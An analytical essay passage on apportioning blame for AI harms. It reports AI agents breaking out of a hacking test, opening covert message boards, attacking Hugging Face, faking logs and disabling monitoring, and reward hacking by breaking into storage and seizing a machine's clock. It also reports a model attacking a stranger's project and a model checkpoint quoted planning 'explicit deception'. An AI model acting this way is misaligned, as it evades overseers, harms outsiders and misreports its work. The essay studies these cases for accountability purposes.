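A test measures a model without changing it, so ExploitGym's scores can't have taught these agents to look for ways around the rules. OpenAI searched the research model's training for the source of the habit. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it, and the grader rewarded the copy. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but its tools couldn't set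 one. It took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time, and received the reward.

Both behaviors scored higher than giving up, the harmless alternative. OpenAI also found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model. The published examples happened inside OpenAI's own systems, so the attack on an outside company looks like misgeneralization from behavior that graders had rewarded in training. The people to examine first are those who built the broken tasks and those who should have noticed what the graders were rewarding.

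This evidence is weaker than a retraining test. One would expect the rate to rise during training, as it did, if rewards were the cause, but OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with a model trained without those rewards. No one outside the company has checked whether the rewards were the cause, either. METR and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and read transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, mostly with the help of AI, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behavior arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. METR took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

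### What OpenAI knew before July 8

The board that led to the attack was not the agents' first. OpenAI's two August accounts describe a series of warnings:

| Date | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents on the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know what the board meant |
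| June 27 | An alarm led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted its cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 8 | Agents set up new message boards and got back online | OpenAI noticed on July 19 |

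The person on call on June 27 may have made a poor decision, but the more serious failure is that the company knew about the board in June and the leaders handling the July incident did not understand it. This is another case of the problem of many hands. OpenAI had no clear rule for who must be told about a misbehaving model or who could stop a run, and it has since promised to write one. The managers who could have written it earlier are more to blame than the person on call.

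OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when agents had an unauthorized board and internet access, and it believes this training reinforced the use of improvised channels. If someone had heeded the warning and stopped the runs in May, the model might have been less likely to try the same thing in July.

OpenAI's strongest defense is that some safeguards had to be off, because a filter that blocks hacking would make a test of hacking useless. But this doesn't explain why there were no safeguards that only contain or monitor a model. OpenAI later found that its ordinary ChatGPT setup, including the model's standing instructions, could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Even that might not have been enough with tens of thousands of agents running, because one agent's discovery was available to all the others on the board.

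The lack of monitoring is harder to excuse. OpenAI already had AI monitors that read its models' reasoning, and used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The current monitoring was developed with hindsight, so July's version might have done worse. Still, the agents discussed their plans openly, and reading their reasoning would not have spoiled the measurement.

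Investigators in such a case should also check whether the agents altered the records. METR found 96 transcripts, about 7% of its collection, in which agents had faked the record of some of their actions. The fakes were small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts the company observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, and METR could not rule out subtler changes. Investigators should prefer logs that the model could not access.

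### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It accuses OpenAI of unfair and deceptive business practices under California's unfair competition law, including false assurances that it kept its experiments under strict control. It also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning a condition that endangers the community at large.

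The foreseeability claim is mostly right for the decision to restart the tests on July 7. Two days earlier, OpenAI had learned that agents in this same evaluation had taken over one of its own services. A reasonable company would have expected them to try again and worried about where they might go next. The law doesn't require that anyone could have predicted an operation by 700 agents in detail, which nobody could have done. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents mounting an attack without authorization. The claim is weaker for May, when the internal team may not have seen how far the agents had gone. OpenAI's investigation found that an agent had used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credentials as early as May 13, but OpenAI doesn't say that anybody knew it then.

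Some of the state's evidence concerns later events. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cites an October disclosure that agents inside OpenAI had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. This disclosure can't show what OpenAI should have foreseen in July, but it helps the state argue that the danger continues. That matters because a court can order a company to end a nuisance only if the nuisance is ongoing.

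The state also accuses OpenAI of hiding the scale of the problem. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that company officials acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing and then refused to give full details. OpenAI had disclosed 27 incidents, which leaves more than 50 unexplained. The count alone is weak evidence of blame, since it may include both an agent that looked up an answer on a forbidden website and one that attacked another company. But each incident before July was a possible warning, so the missing details could show how much OpenAI knew.

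One of the complaint's allegations seems doubtful. It says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, its own alarm came first, and it then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face's July 16 announcement fits this version, because Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were. Being right about this helps OpenAI little, since on either account it found out after the attack was over.

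OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The point about other labs could hurt OpenAI's defense, because a danger that every lab had identified is one that OpenAI could foresee. If the other labs were equally careless, that would be a reason to examine them too rather than to excuse OpenAI, just as the owners of the tugboats without radios could not excuse themselves by pointing to other owners.

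Neither of California's claims requires a court to divide fault, so OpenAI can't reduce its liability by pointing to impossible tasks in the benchmark or flaws in Hugging Face's software. The court decides whether OpenAI's practices were unfair or deceptive and whether they created a public danger. If so, it can order OpenAI to change them and set penalties based on the company's own violations. This suits a case meant to prevent the next attack, but a win for California would not establish how much of the blame belonged to OpenAI.

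The consumer group Public Citizen and other plaintiffs brought another suit in November 2026, against several developers. Suing several companies can again raise the problem of how to divide blame among them. If the plaintiffs want a court to order changes, it can judge each company's practices separately, but if they want money for a particular injury, they normally have to show whose model caused it, and perhaps how much each company contributed.

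### Could Hugging Face or a prosecutor sue instead?

Hugging Face may have difficulty suing OpenAI for negligence, because negligence law gives limited protection against purely financial losses and nobody suffered bodily harm. OpenAI could also argue that Hugging Face was partly at fault for the flaws in its software, but this would be a weak reason to reduce OpenAI's blame. Hugging Face did not know about the flaws, detected the attack before OpenAI did, and had no say in the test.

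Weil's case for strict liability is stronger here than for chatbots because few companies run swarms of persistent hacking agents with the safeguards off, and the outsiders who bear the risk get little in return. A court would still ask how far reasonable care could have reduced the danger. OpenAI's own claims about monitoring suggest that ordinary precautions would have reduced it a great deal, which favors treating the case as negligence.

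The security expert Bruce Schneier asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the federal law against computer hacking. He compared the attack to the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student released in 1988 and that spread across the early internet. But the two cases differ in intent, because the student designed the worm to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI wanted its agents to stay inside its own. A prosecutor could probably show that OpenAI took a serious risk, but would struggle to show that anyone there intended the break-in.

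### When the tester is not the developer

OpenAI built the model, ran the test and failed to notice the result, so there was little blame to divide between organizations. In another July 2026 test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

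To divide responsibility in both cases, it helps to ask who wrote the scoring, who chose how the AI was isolated, who was watching it, and who had been warned by earlier incidents.

| Question | Hugging Face intrusion | AI Security Institute test |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the scoring? | OpenAI, in training and in the test | Anthropic in training, and the institute in the test |
| Who chose the isolation? | OpenAI | The institute |
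| Who was watching? | OpenAI, without its reasoning monitors | Mainly the institute |
| Who had been warned? | OpenAI, from late May | Anyone still running such tests after OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 |

Anthropic's October 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, explains that the test ran with internet access on and the cyber safeguards off. As with OpenAI's test, there was a good reason to turn off the safeguards. Internet access was a separate choice, and it allowed the model to reach a stranger. The institute should have used a copy of the software project on its own computers if it could. If the test needed the real internet, the institute should have had someone ready to stop the model before it contacted anyone outside.

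The institute might answer that a well-behaved model would not have attacked a stranger even with the internet available. To examine this, it replayed the scenario with changes. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), it reports that telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. So the original behavior probably wasn't just a misunderstanding that clearer instructions would have prevented. That moves some of the responsibility to Anthropic, which trained the model. (The model often agreed, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful, which bears on its own guilt.)

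Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and did not attribute it to the test's design. In the replays, newer Claude models also attacked less often, which suggests that a safer model was possible, although not necessarily by July. But the newer models also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognizing a test and might disappear in real use.

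On this evidence, Anthropic is mainly responsible for the model's readiness to attack, and the institute is mainly responsible for exposing a real person to it. Neither report shows that a particular grader rewarded the behavior, so the case against Anthropic is that it trained a model with a dangerous tendency. That case would be stronger if a score test found such a reward. The institute deserves more of the blame for the risk to the maintainer because it could have removed that risk without changing the model. Anthropic's share would grow if it knew about the tendency and didn't tell the institute, or if it agreed to turn off the safeguards without asking how the institute would contain the model.

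## Deciding whether the model can bear any blame

Every party judged so far has been a person, a company or a public body. The model remains, and in one way it is the most obvious suspect because it wrote the advice about the pills. It is easy to decide whether a court could make the model pay, but much harder to decide whether it could deserve blame.

### The model's legal position

A model isn't a legal person, so it can't own property, owe anyone a duty or appear as a defendant. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges, confirmed this for England and Wales in July 2026, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The taskforce also concluded that nobody is liable for an AI system's acts the way an employer is liable for an employee's. A company is liable for its own carelessness with the system, or for its staff's.

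American law also places blame on a human or a company. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the case as an example of a moral crumple zone. The driver had been distracted, so the charge had some basis, but the driver had not designed the car.

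Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have gone further and passed laws that declare AI non-conscious, deny it personhood or do something related. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve states with such bills, including these four. Tony Rost argues in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that such laws should at least expire after some years, because the science may change. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wanted to stop companies from shifting blame for accidents onto the AI. That is a sensible aim, but a state can achieve it without ruling on consciousness.

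California's AB 316 bars any defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025). The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of "any other person or entity". The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

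No defendant was known to have won with the forbidden argument. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) cites Air Canada's failed attempt to avoid responsibility for its chatbot as an example of a defendant trying it. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that an early version of the bill would exclude relevant evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text addresses this concern by listing the evidence that defendants can still use.

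The developer in the invented case therefore can't say that the chatbot decided by itself to praise the user. It can say that nobody could have foreseen the advice. This claim is about the developer, so an investigator can check it against the developer's tests, emails and warnings. Nothing the developer did or failed to do could disprove the claim that the AI acted on its own.

### A share that nobody pays

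Suppose a jury puts 30% of the fault on the model anyway, divides the other 70% among the three companies, and assigns none to the user. This isn't as strange as it sounds, because some states let juries assign a percentage to someone who isn't in court, such as a driver who fled. The effect depends on how the state collects the award. Under several liability, each wrongdoer pays only its own percentage. California uses a mix in negligence cases: defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, but each pays only its own percentage of the damages for pain and suffering. These are the amounts the user could collect on a loss of $1 million, assuming that $400,000 of it is for pain and suffering:

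| Rule | No share for the model | 30% on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $1,000,000 | $700,000 |
| California's mix | $1,000,000 | $880,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The first row shows why companies might like the idea. The model has no money, so the user loses $300,000 and the companies keep it. Under joint and several liability the user loses nothing, but the model's share has no effect, because the company that pays it cannot recover the money from anyone. AB 316 should prevent the result in the middle row, although a determined lawyer might argue that a model is an "entity" whose fault the jury can weigh.

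If the user is also partly at fault, assigning 30% of the fault to the model normally still reduces the user's award by 30%. A user who is 20% at fault would collect $800,000 if the model were assigned none. If the model's share comes proportionally from everyone, the user's share falls to 14% and the companies' to 56%, and the user collects $560,000. The exception is a user who is 60% at fault in a state that bars recovery at 51%. Without the model's share, that user gets nothing. With it, the user's share falls to 42%, and where courts look only at the victim's own percentage, the user could collect the companies' 28%. A rule that helped only the most careless victims would be hard to defend.

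*AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission of England and Wales, considers giving some AI systems legal personality. This might fill gaps in liability and encourage innovation by separating developers from their systems' debts. But developers could also use that separation to avoid liability, and somebody would have to arrange for the systems to hold assets. Mukherjee and Chang describe a proposal to make an AI system a legal person with compulsory insurance and leave its creators liable only for egregious conduct.

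Roman law set a grim precedent by letting an enslaved person manage a fund called a *peculium*. People who did business with that person could usually claim only up to the fund's value, unless the master had ordered the deal. If the chatbot had a fund of $100,000, the user in the first row would collect $800,000. To compensate the user fully, somebody would have to put in $300,000, most obviously the developer. A law that can force the developer to fill the fund can also force it to pay or buy insurance directly.

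The Law Commission also mentions a more ambitious reason, that a system liable for its own acts might have an incentive to behave safely. But a fine can influence a model only if it enters the model's training or instructions. The fine would then be one more score, and the model might learn to avoid detection instead of learning to avoid causing harm.

Companies, temples and rivers can be legal persons even though they cannot think, so lacking a mind does not necessarily bar a model from being one. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the economist Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that such legal persons have always acted through human officeholders who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. A model with legal personality would still need such people, and once they have been found, its legal personality adds little.

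### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

Since Aristotle, philosophers have mostly agreed that moral blame requires control and knowledge. It doesn't depend on having money. A driver who has an unexpected heart attack at the wheel is excused because he lacks control, and a nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug from a mislabeled bottle is excused because she doesn't know it's the wrong drug. Neither excuse works for people who brought the problem on themselves, for instance by ignoring a doctor's warning not to drive.

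In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine learns, there may be nobody who meets both conditions. The maker of an ordinary machine knows what it will do and can change how it behaves. A machine that keeps learning in use develops behavior that its maker did not write and, in Matthias's view, could not in principle predict. He argued that it would then be unjust to blame the maker and make no sense to blame the machine. Matthias called this the responsibility gap and thought society had to choose between giving up such machines and accepting that nobody would be responsible for some of what they did.

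Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. Suppose an autonomous weapon deliberately kills soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose its own targets, and the commander who sent it out did not choose these targets. Sparrow thought that we could hold the weapon itself responsible only if we could punish it, and that it couldn't suffer in the way punishment requires. Because a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each killing, Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

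Some critics deny that there is a gap. Hilbert points to the human choices behind every model. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that people have several ways of holding someone responsible, so when one fails, another usually fits. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller in 2016 compared autonomous weapons with bridges, which engineers build to an agreed safety standard. If a bridge falls because somebody missed the standard, that person is to blame, but if it met the standard and fell in a freak storm, perhaps nobody is. Others accept the gap and propose filling it. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a senior officer could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever a weapon did.

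The most useful comparison for the health chatbot is with bridges. The chatbot's developer could have foreseen that rewarding approval would lead to bad medical advice and took too little care to prevent it, so there is no responsibility gap.

A responsibility gap appears if every company takes care and the user still receives one of the 3 bad answers in 100 that remain. Champagne and Tonkens's solution resembles strict liability more than blame, since signing a form doesn't make anyone careless. Gaps become worrying when companies create them on purpose by building systems too complicated to check and then saying that nobody could have known, though the companies can be blamed for that decision.

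### Does "I was trained to" excuse?

People sometimes defend themselves by saying their employer rewarded what they did. For years, the American bank Wells Fargo set its branch staff aggressive targets for selling accounts and cards to existing customers. Staff who missed the targets risked their jobs. Many employees met them by opening accounts customers had not requested, known inside the bank as "gaming". In September 2016, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced that employees had opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for about 565,000 credit cards that customers may not have authorized.

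The bank had fired about 5,300 employees over roughly five years. Its chief executive, John Stumpf, said at first that there had been no incentive to do bad things. Regulators disagreed and penalized mainly the bank and its senior managers. The bank paid $185 million in 2016 and another $3 billion in 2020 to settle federal criminal and civil investigations. That year, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also banned Stumpf from banking for life, and he paid $17.5 million. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches, paid the same regulator $17 million, accepted a ban, and pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination. In 2023 a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

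This seems a roughly fair division, though the staff suffered heavily for a system they had not designed. The targets reduced the staff's blame but did not remove it. The staff knew before joining the bank that opening an account in someone else's name was wrong, and they could refuse or report it, although some who reported it said the bank had punished them. Their fault did not reduce the executives' blame, because moral blame does not have to add up to a fixed total.

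The bank's staff already had consciences when the sales targets tempted them. A chatbot, by contrast, has no character from before its training that the reward could tempt, because training made whatever character it has. It did learn a great deal from human writing before any grader scored it, including that stopping a blood thinner is dangerous, but that stage was also part of its training.

The philosopher Susan Wolf described a closer human case in 1987. JoJo's father, a brutal dictator, raises him to share his values. As an adult, JoJo does terrible things that he fully endorses. Wolf argued that JoJo isn't responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that his actions were wrong. Other philosophers reply that nobody chooses their upbringing, so if this excuses JoJo, it might excuse everyone. In an influential account, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that control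 depends on whether people act through a process of their own that responds to reasons. JoJo would then be excused only to the extent that he can't respond to moral reasons. Researchers can partly test whether a model is able to respond to such reasons.

### What models do with knowledge of their grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) studied whether models act on what they believe their grader rewards. This is hard to measure because a model that serves its developer behaves the same as one that serves its grader whenever the developer and grader want the same thing. The researchers therefore gave models beliefs in which the developer and grader wanted different things.

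The researchers used four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training, so none was the model OpenAI released. They then trained copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For example, one copy's documents might say that a grader rewards single quotation marks in computer code and that OpenAI's leadership wants double ones, while another copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents never showed an AI acting on either preference, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. If each copy wrote code with the quotation marks its grader was said to reward, the model was siding with the grader over OpenAI's leadership.

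Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with an invented European law or with what users or OpenAI's leadership wanted. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader produced much less change. If later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing any document, every conflict should have shown a similar rise.

Quotation marks harm nobody, so the researchers repeated the method with honesty. In this test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a coding task that it could complete only by using it. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

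| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint could keep its promise, and did so 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

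In one attempt, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treated broken promises as a serious failure. It reasoned that its graders usually checked whether the code passed its tests, and it planned to make the promise and break it. It then wrote in its notes, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor. Let's implement." It used the tool without telling the supervisor.

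The method seems to measure something real. Højmark and colleagues also tried it on models that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained to cheat on programming tests. In one comparison of coding style, this training raised one open model's average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 percentage points to 86, but raised another's only from 2 to 15. This matched Redwood's impression that the second model had learned less from its rewards.

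However, the o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. Training a model on invented documents might also change more than the intended belief. The results show that this kind of training can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but not how often a released model would deceive a patient.

### Calling an act harmful and doing it anyway

Claude Mythos 5 also often agreed that attacking a stranger's software project would be harmful, though it attacked in the replayed tests. If models can recognize that an act is harmful and still do it, ignorance is not a good excuse for them, at least in the limited sense that the relevant fact was available to them. Telling a model that an act is harmful may also do little to prevent the act. A developer can't establish that a model is safe by asking it what it thinks of an act.

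Whether such a model fully meets the knowledge condition is less clear. When a person says that lying is wrong and then lies, we assume that the same mind produced both the statement and the lie, and that the person could have acted on the statement. A model asked about ethics in one conversation and given a task in another may draw on separate habits that training never connected. The o3 example is harder to explain this way, because the model named the deception and carried it out in the same train of thought.

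By Fischer and Ravizza's test, the late checkpoint responds to reasons, since changing its beliefs about reward dramatically changed its conduct. But the leadership's wish for honesty had little influence when the grader rewarded something else. We blame a person who is honest only when it benefits them because we think they could come to care about honesty for its own sake, but nobody knows whether a model could. Blame is also partly a demand for an apology or a change of heart, and the health chatbot would probably not even remember the user.

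The best conclusion for now is that nobody has shown that the model deserves a share of the blame, so investigators should leave it out. That could change. Rost cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI will have some kind of inner experience within a decade. Inner experience wouldn't be enough for blame, since dogs have it and we don't hold them morally responsible, but it would answer Sparrow's point that a machine can't suffer punishment.

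Even if a model deserved blame, its developer would deserve no less. If a developer's own tests show a model describing an act as harmful and then doing it, the developer has been warned. If it releases the model anyway, the model's apparent knowledge is evidence against the developer.

### Using the model's conduct without blaming it

Excluding the model from blame makes laws that depend on intent hard to apply. Suppose a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a senator. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must usually prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The company didn't know the statement existed, and the chatbot has no state of mind that the law recognizes.

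Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that rules like this could leave the use of AI immune from liability. They propose applying objective standards, such as reasonable care, to the people and companies that design, train and use the system, rather than looking for an intention. For copyright, they would consider whether a company had done enough to reduce the risk of infringement, instead of litigating every output. In the senator's case, a court taking this approach would examine what the company did to prevent false accusations.

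Ayres and Balkin claimed only that the AI agents of their time lacked intentions of the human kind. A model that writes out a plan to deceive someone looks closer to having such an intention. But Ayres and Balkin's solution doesn't depend on whether AI agents have intentions, because a company that skipped an obvious test was careless whether or not its model meant to cause harm.

Others would keep the language of intent. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the system a person. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post about the Hugging Face attack, goes further and proposes treating a model's acts and intent as those of whoever deployed it, even in criminal law. A commenter objected that someone whose dog bites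 a stranger should pay for the stitches, but nobody should treat the owner as having bitten the stranger on purpose. That objection is right about blame, because a conviction for intentional hacking should mean that some human intended the hacking.

Mukherjee and Chang's proposal, which they call operational agency, uses the system as evidence about its makers. They describe it as a legal fiction that a court can see through, unlike a corporation, which can hide the people behind it. The court would examine three features of the system:

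| Feature of the system | What it is evidence of | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| What it aims at | The makers' intent | The approval weight of 0.4 suggests a wish to be liked, but no wish that patients stop their pills |
| What it can predict | What the makers could have foreseen | If someone asks directly, the chatbot explains that stopping a blood thinner can cause a stroke |
| Its safeguards | The makers' care | Nobody tested the grader on medical questions |

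This is a good way to read a grader, because a grader records what somebody decided to reward. Mukherjee and Chang argue that a reward designed to get around copyright would be direct evidence of intent to infringe, while one that maximizes engagement at all costs suggests recklessness or negligence. The approval score is closer to the second kind of reward.

The middle row needs more caution. A model that has learned from much of the internet can describe almost any danger if someone raises it, so treating everything it can predict as foreseeable would leave developers with no defense. Mukherjee and Chang leave the limits to the courts. It would be sensible to count a prediction only if the system recorded it as a warning or a careful developer would have asked about it. By that standard, the row still counts against the developer in the invented case, because a company that sells to health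 apps should ask about medicines.

The first row can also mislead an investigator who infers intent from the model's behavior instead of from its grader, because misgeneralized behavior may not reflect anything that anyone wanted.

### Correction without guilt

A developer can retrain, restrict or withdraw a model because it is dangerous, whoever was at fault. The developer only needs to know whether the harm is likely to happen again. In the invented case, it should therefore repair its grader as soon as it sees the problem, without waiting for anyone to divide the blame.

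Under the forum post, one commenter suggested "jail" for a model that commits a crime. Nobody could run it or closely related models for a set period, and its creators would have to prove that it had improved before it returned. Another replied that this would punish companies that had built harmless products on the same model, and that people can trick almost any model into doing something illegal. Both have a point. A regulator may have good reason to take a dangerous model off the market, but this is a product recall, and it hurts the developer and its customers. Since a model can't serve a sentence, the ban should last until the model is safe.

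Correcting a model can also fail in a way that repairing a brake doesn't. Højmark and colleagues warn that retraining may teach a model what its graders reward in one setting without changing its priorities, because a model that predicts the grader's wishes scores as well as one that shares the developer's wishes. Inoculation prompting, which changes the prompt to alter what a model learns from a reward, may help, but results have been mixed.

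The promise-breaking figures show how easily a developer could be misled. A developer that had rewarded honesty and found that the late checkpoint broke its promise only 9% of the time might have announced that the problem was nearly solved. But the same checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader wanted the task finished. After correcting a model, a developer should therefore test it again when the model believes that nobody is rewarding the new behavior.

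## Dividing responsibility into shares

If the model gets no share, the shares of the people and companies in the invented case must add up to 100%. The investigators already know what each of them did and could have done instead. To turn that into percentages, they need some arithmetic, but mostly they have to compare different kinds of failure.

### What courts compare

Section 8 of the American Law Institute's restatement on apportionment lists two factors for judges and juries to weigh for each party whose legal responsibility the plaintiff has established. The first is the nature of the conduct that created the risk, including whether the party knew of the risk, was indifferent to it or intended the harm. The second is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. The restatement gives no formula for combining them, so jurors decide each party's numerical share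 after hearing the evidence.

California's standard jury instruction, quoted in *Hedding Kelton v. Madrigal* (2023), requires jurors to assign a percentage of responsibility to each person whose fault was a substantial factor in the harm. The percentages must total 100. According to Justia's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (CACI is the state's set of standard civil instructions), a defendant who wants a smaller share generally has to prove that the victim, another defendant or an absent party deserves more than zero. If the user in the invented case had never heard of the ratings supplier and didn't sue it, the developer would have to prove the supplier's fault.

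According to the same page, a company that is liable only because it employs the person at fault has the same share as that employee, which avoids counting anyone twice. The developer therefore doesn't get one percentage for its training lead's fault and another for being the lead's employer.

Votruba (2020) had people read about the same car accident and divide the responsibility among the defendant, the plaintiff and outside factors. The defendant's share varied widely between participants. A deliberating jury probably evens out some of this variation, but a single verdict is still weak evidence of what another jury would decide.

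### Two juries' percentages

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta 70% responsible and Google's YouTube 30% responsible for harm to a 20-year-old woman whom the court called K.G.M. She said that she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this worsened her mental health. The jurors found both companies negligent and set the damages at $3 million. They also found that both had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and awarded another $3 million in punitive damages, divided in the same proportions. Fortune (2026) reported that the jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days, and the plaintiff's lawyers told MLex that ten of the 12 had sided with K.G.M.

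Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied Google and Meta a new trial on June 9 (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026). Both have since appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

Meta's 70% is its share of responsibility when compared only with YouTube. The jury's *Verdict Form* listed just those two companies, and their percentages had to add up to 100%. The jury gave no percentage to K.G.M., or to TikTok and Snap, which had settled before the trial. California allows shares for absent parties, including defendants who have settled, as Justia's *CACI No. 3933. Damages From Multiple Defendants* explains. If TikTok and Snap had been on the form, Meta's share might have been much lower for the same conduct.

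The case resembles a rewarded AI failure in one important way. K.G.M. argued that the companies had built their products to hold children's attention, and Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era of Social Media* describes internal documents in which executives discussed the addictive effects. A recommendation algorithm that learns to maximize viewing time is graded on attention, much as the health chatbot was graded on approval. But K.G.M.'s lawyers also attacked features such as autoplay, which engineers write directly. Meta and YouTube also made separate products that reached the same child, so the jury did not have to divide the blame for one product between the company that weighted a score and the company that sold it the ratings.

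*Benavides v. Tesla* divided responsibility between a car's maker and its driver. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. CBT News reports that McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

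The plaintiffs said the car lacked three safety features: limits on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. Tesla's *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) replied that no car of that year had all three, that McGee had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator, and that he admitted he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Business groups support the appeal, and the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) warns that companies will stop adding safety technology if a jury can punish them for not adding more.

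The jury put Angulo's losses at $70 million, and Tesla's 33% share came to $23.1 million. Florida has largely abolished joint liability, so Tesla owed nothing toward McGee's share. The estate's award against Tesla was $19.5 million, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Punitive damages, which the jury set separately, made up $200 million of the $243 million total. Tesla argues that Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensation left after the reduction for shared fault, or roughly $128 million. If Tesla is right and a jury awards the maximum, each extra percentage point of fault raises a company's total damages by four times the increase in compensation.

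*Benavides* resembles the health app case more in who was involved than in what went wrong. The plaintiffs blamed missing safeguards, not behavior that Autopilot had learned from a grader. McGee's 67% is also a poor guide to how much blame a user who stopped taking a medicine should bear. McGee kept his foot on the accelerator without watching the road, and endangered strangers. The health app's user asked the chatbot whether their plan was safe, and it praised the plan. The user still bears some responsibility for ignoring the leaflet, and 10% seems fair.

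### How close did each party come to making the difference?

Juries rarely explain their percentages, so investigators may want a method that somebody else can check. In 2004 the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed one for the causal part of the question. Let k be the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on one party's choice alone. That party's degree of responsibility is then

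1 ÷ (k + 1)

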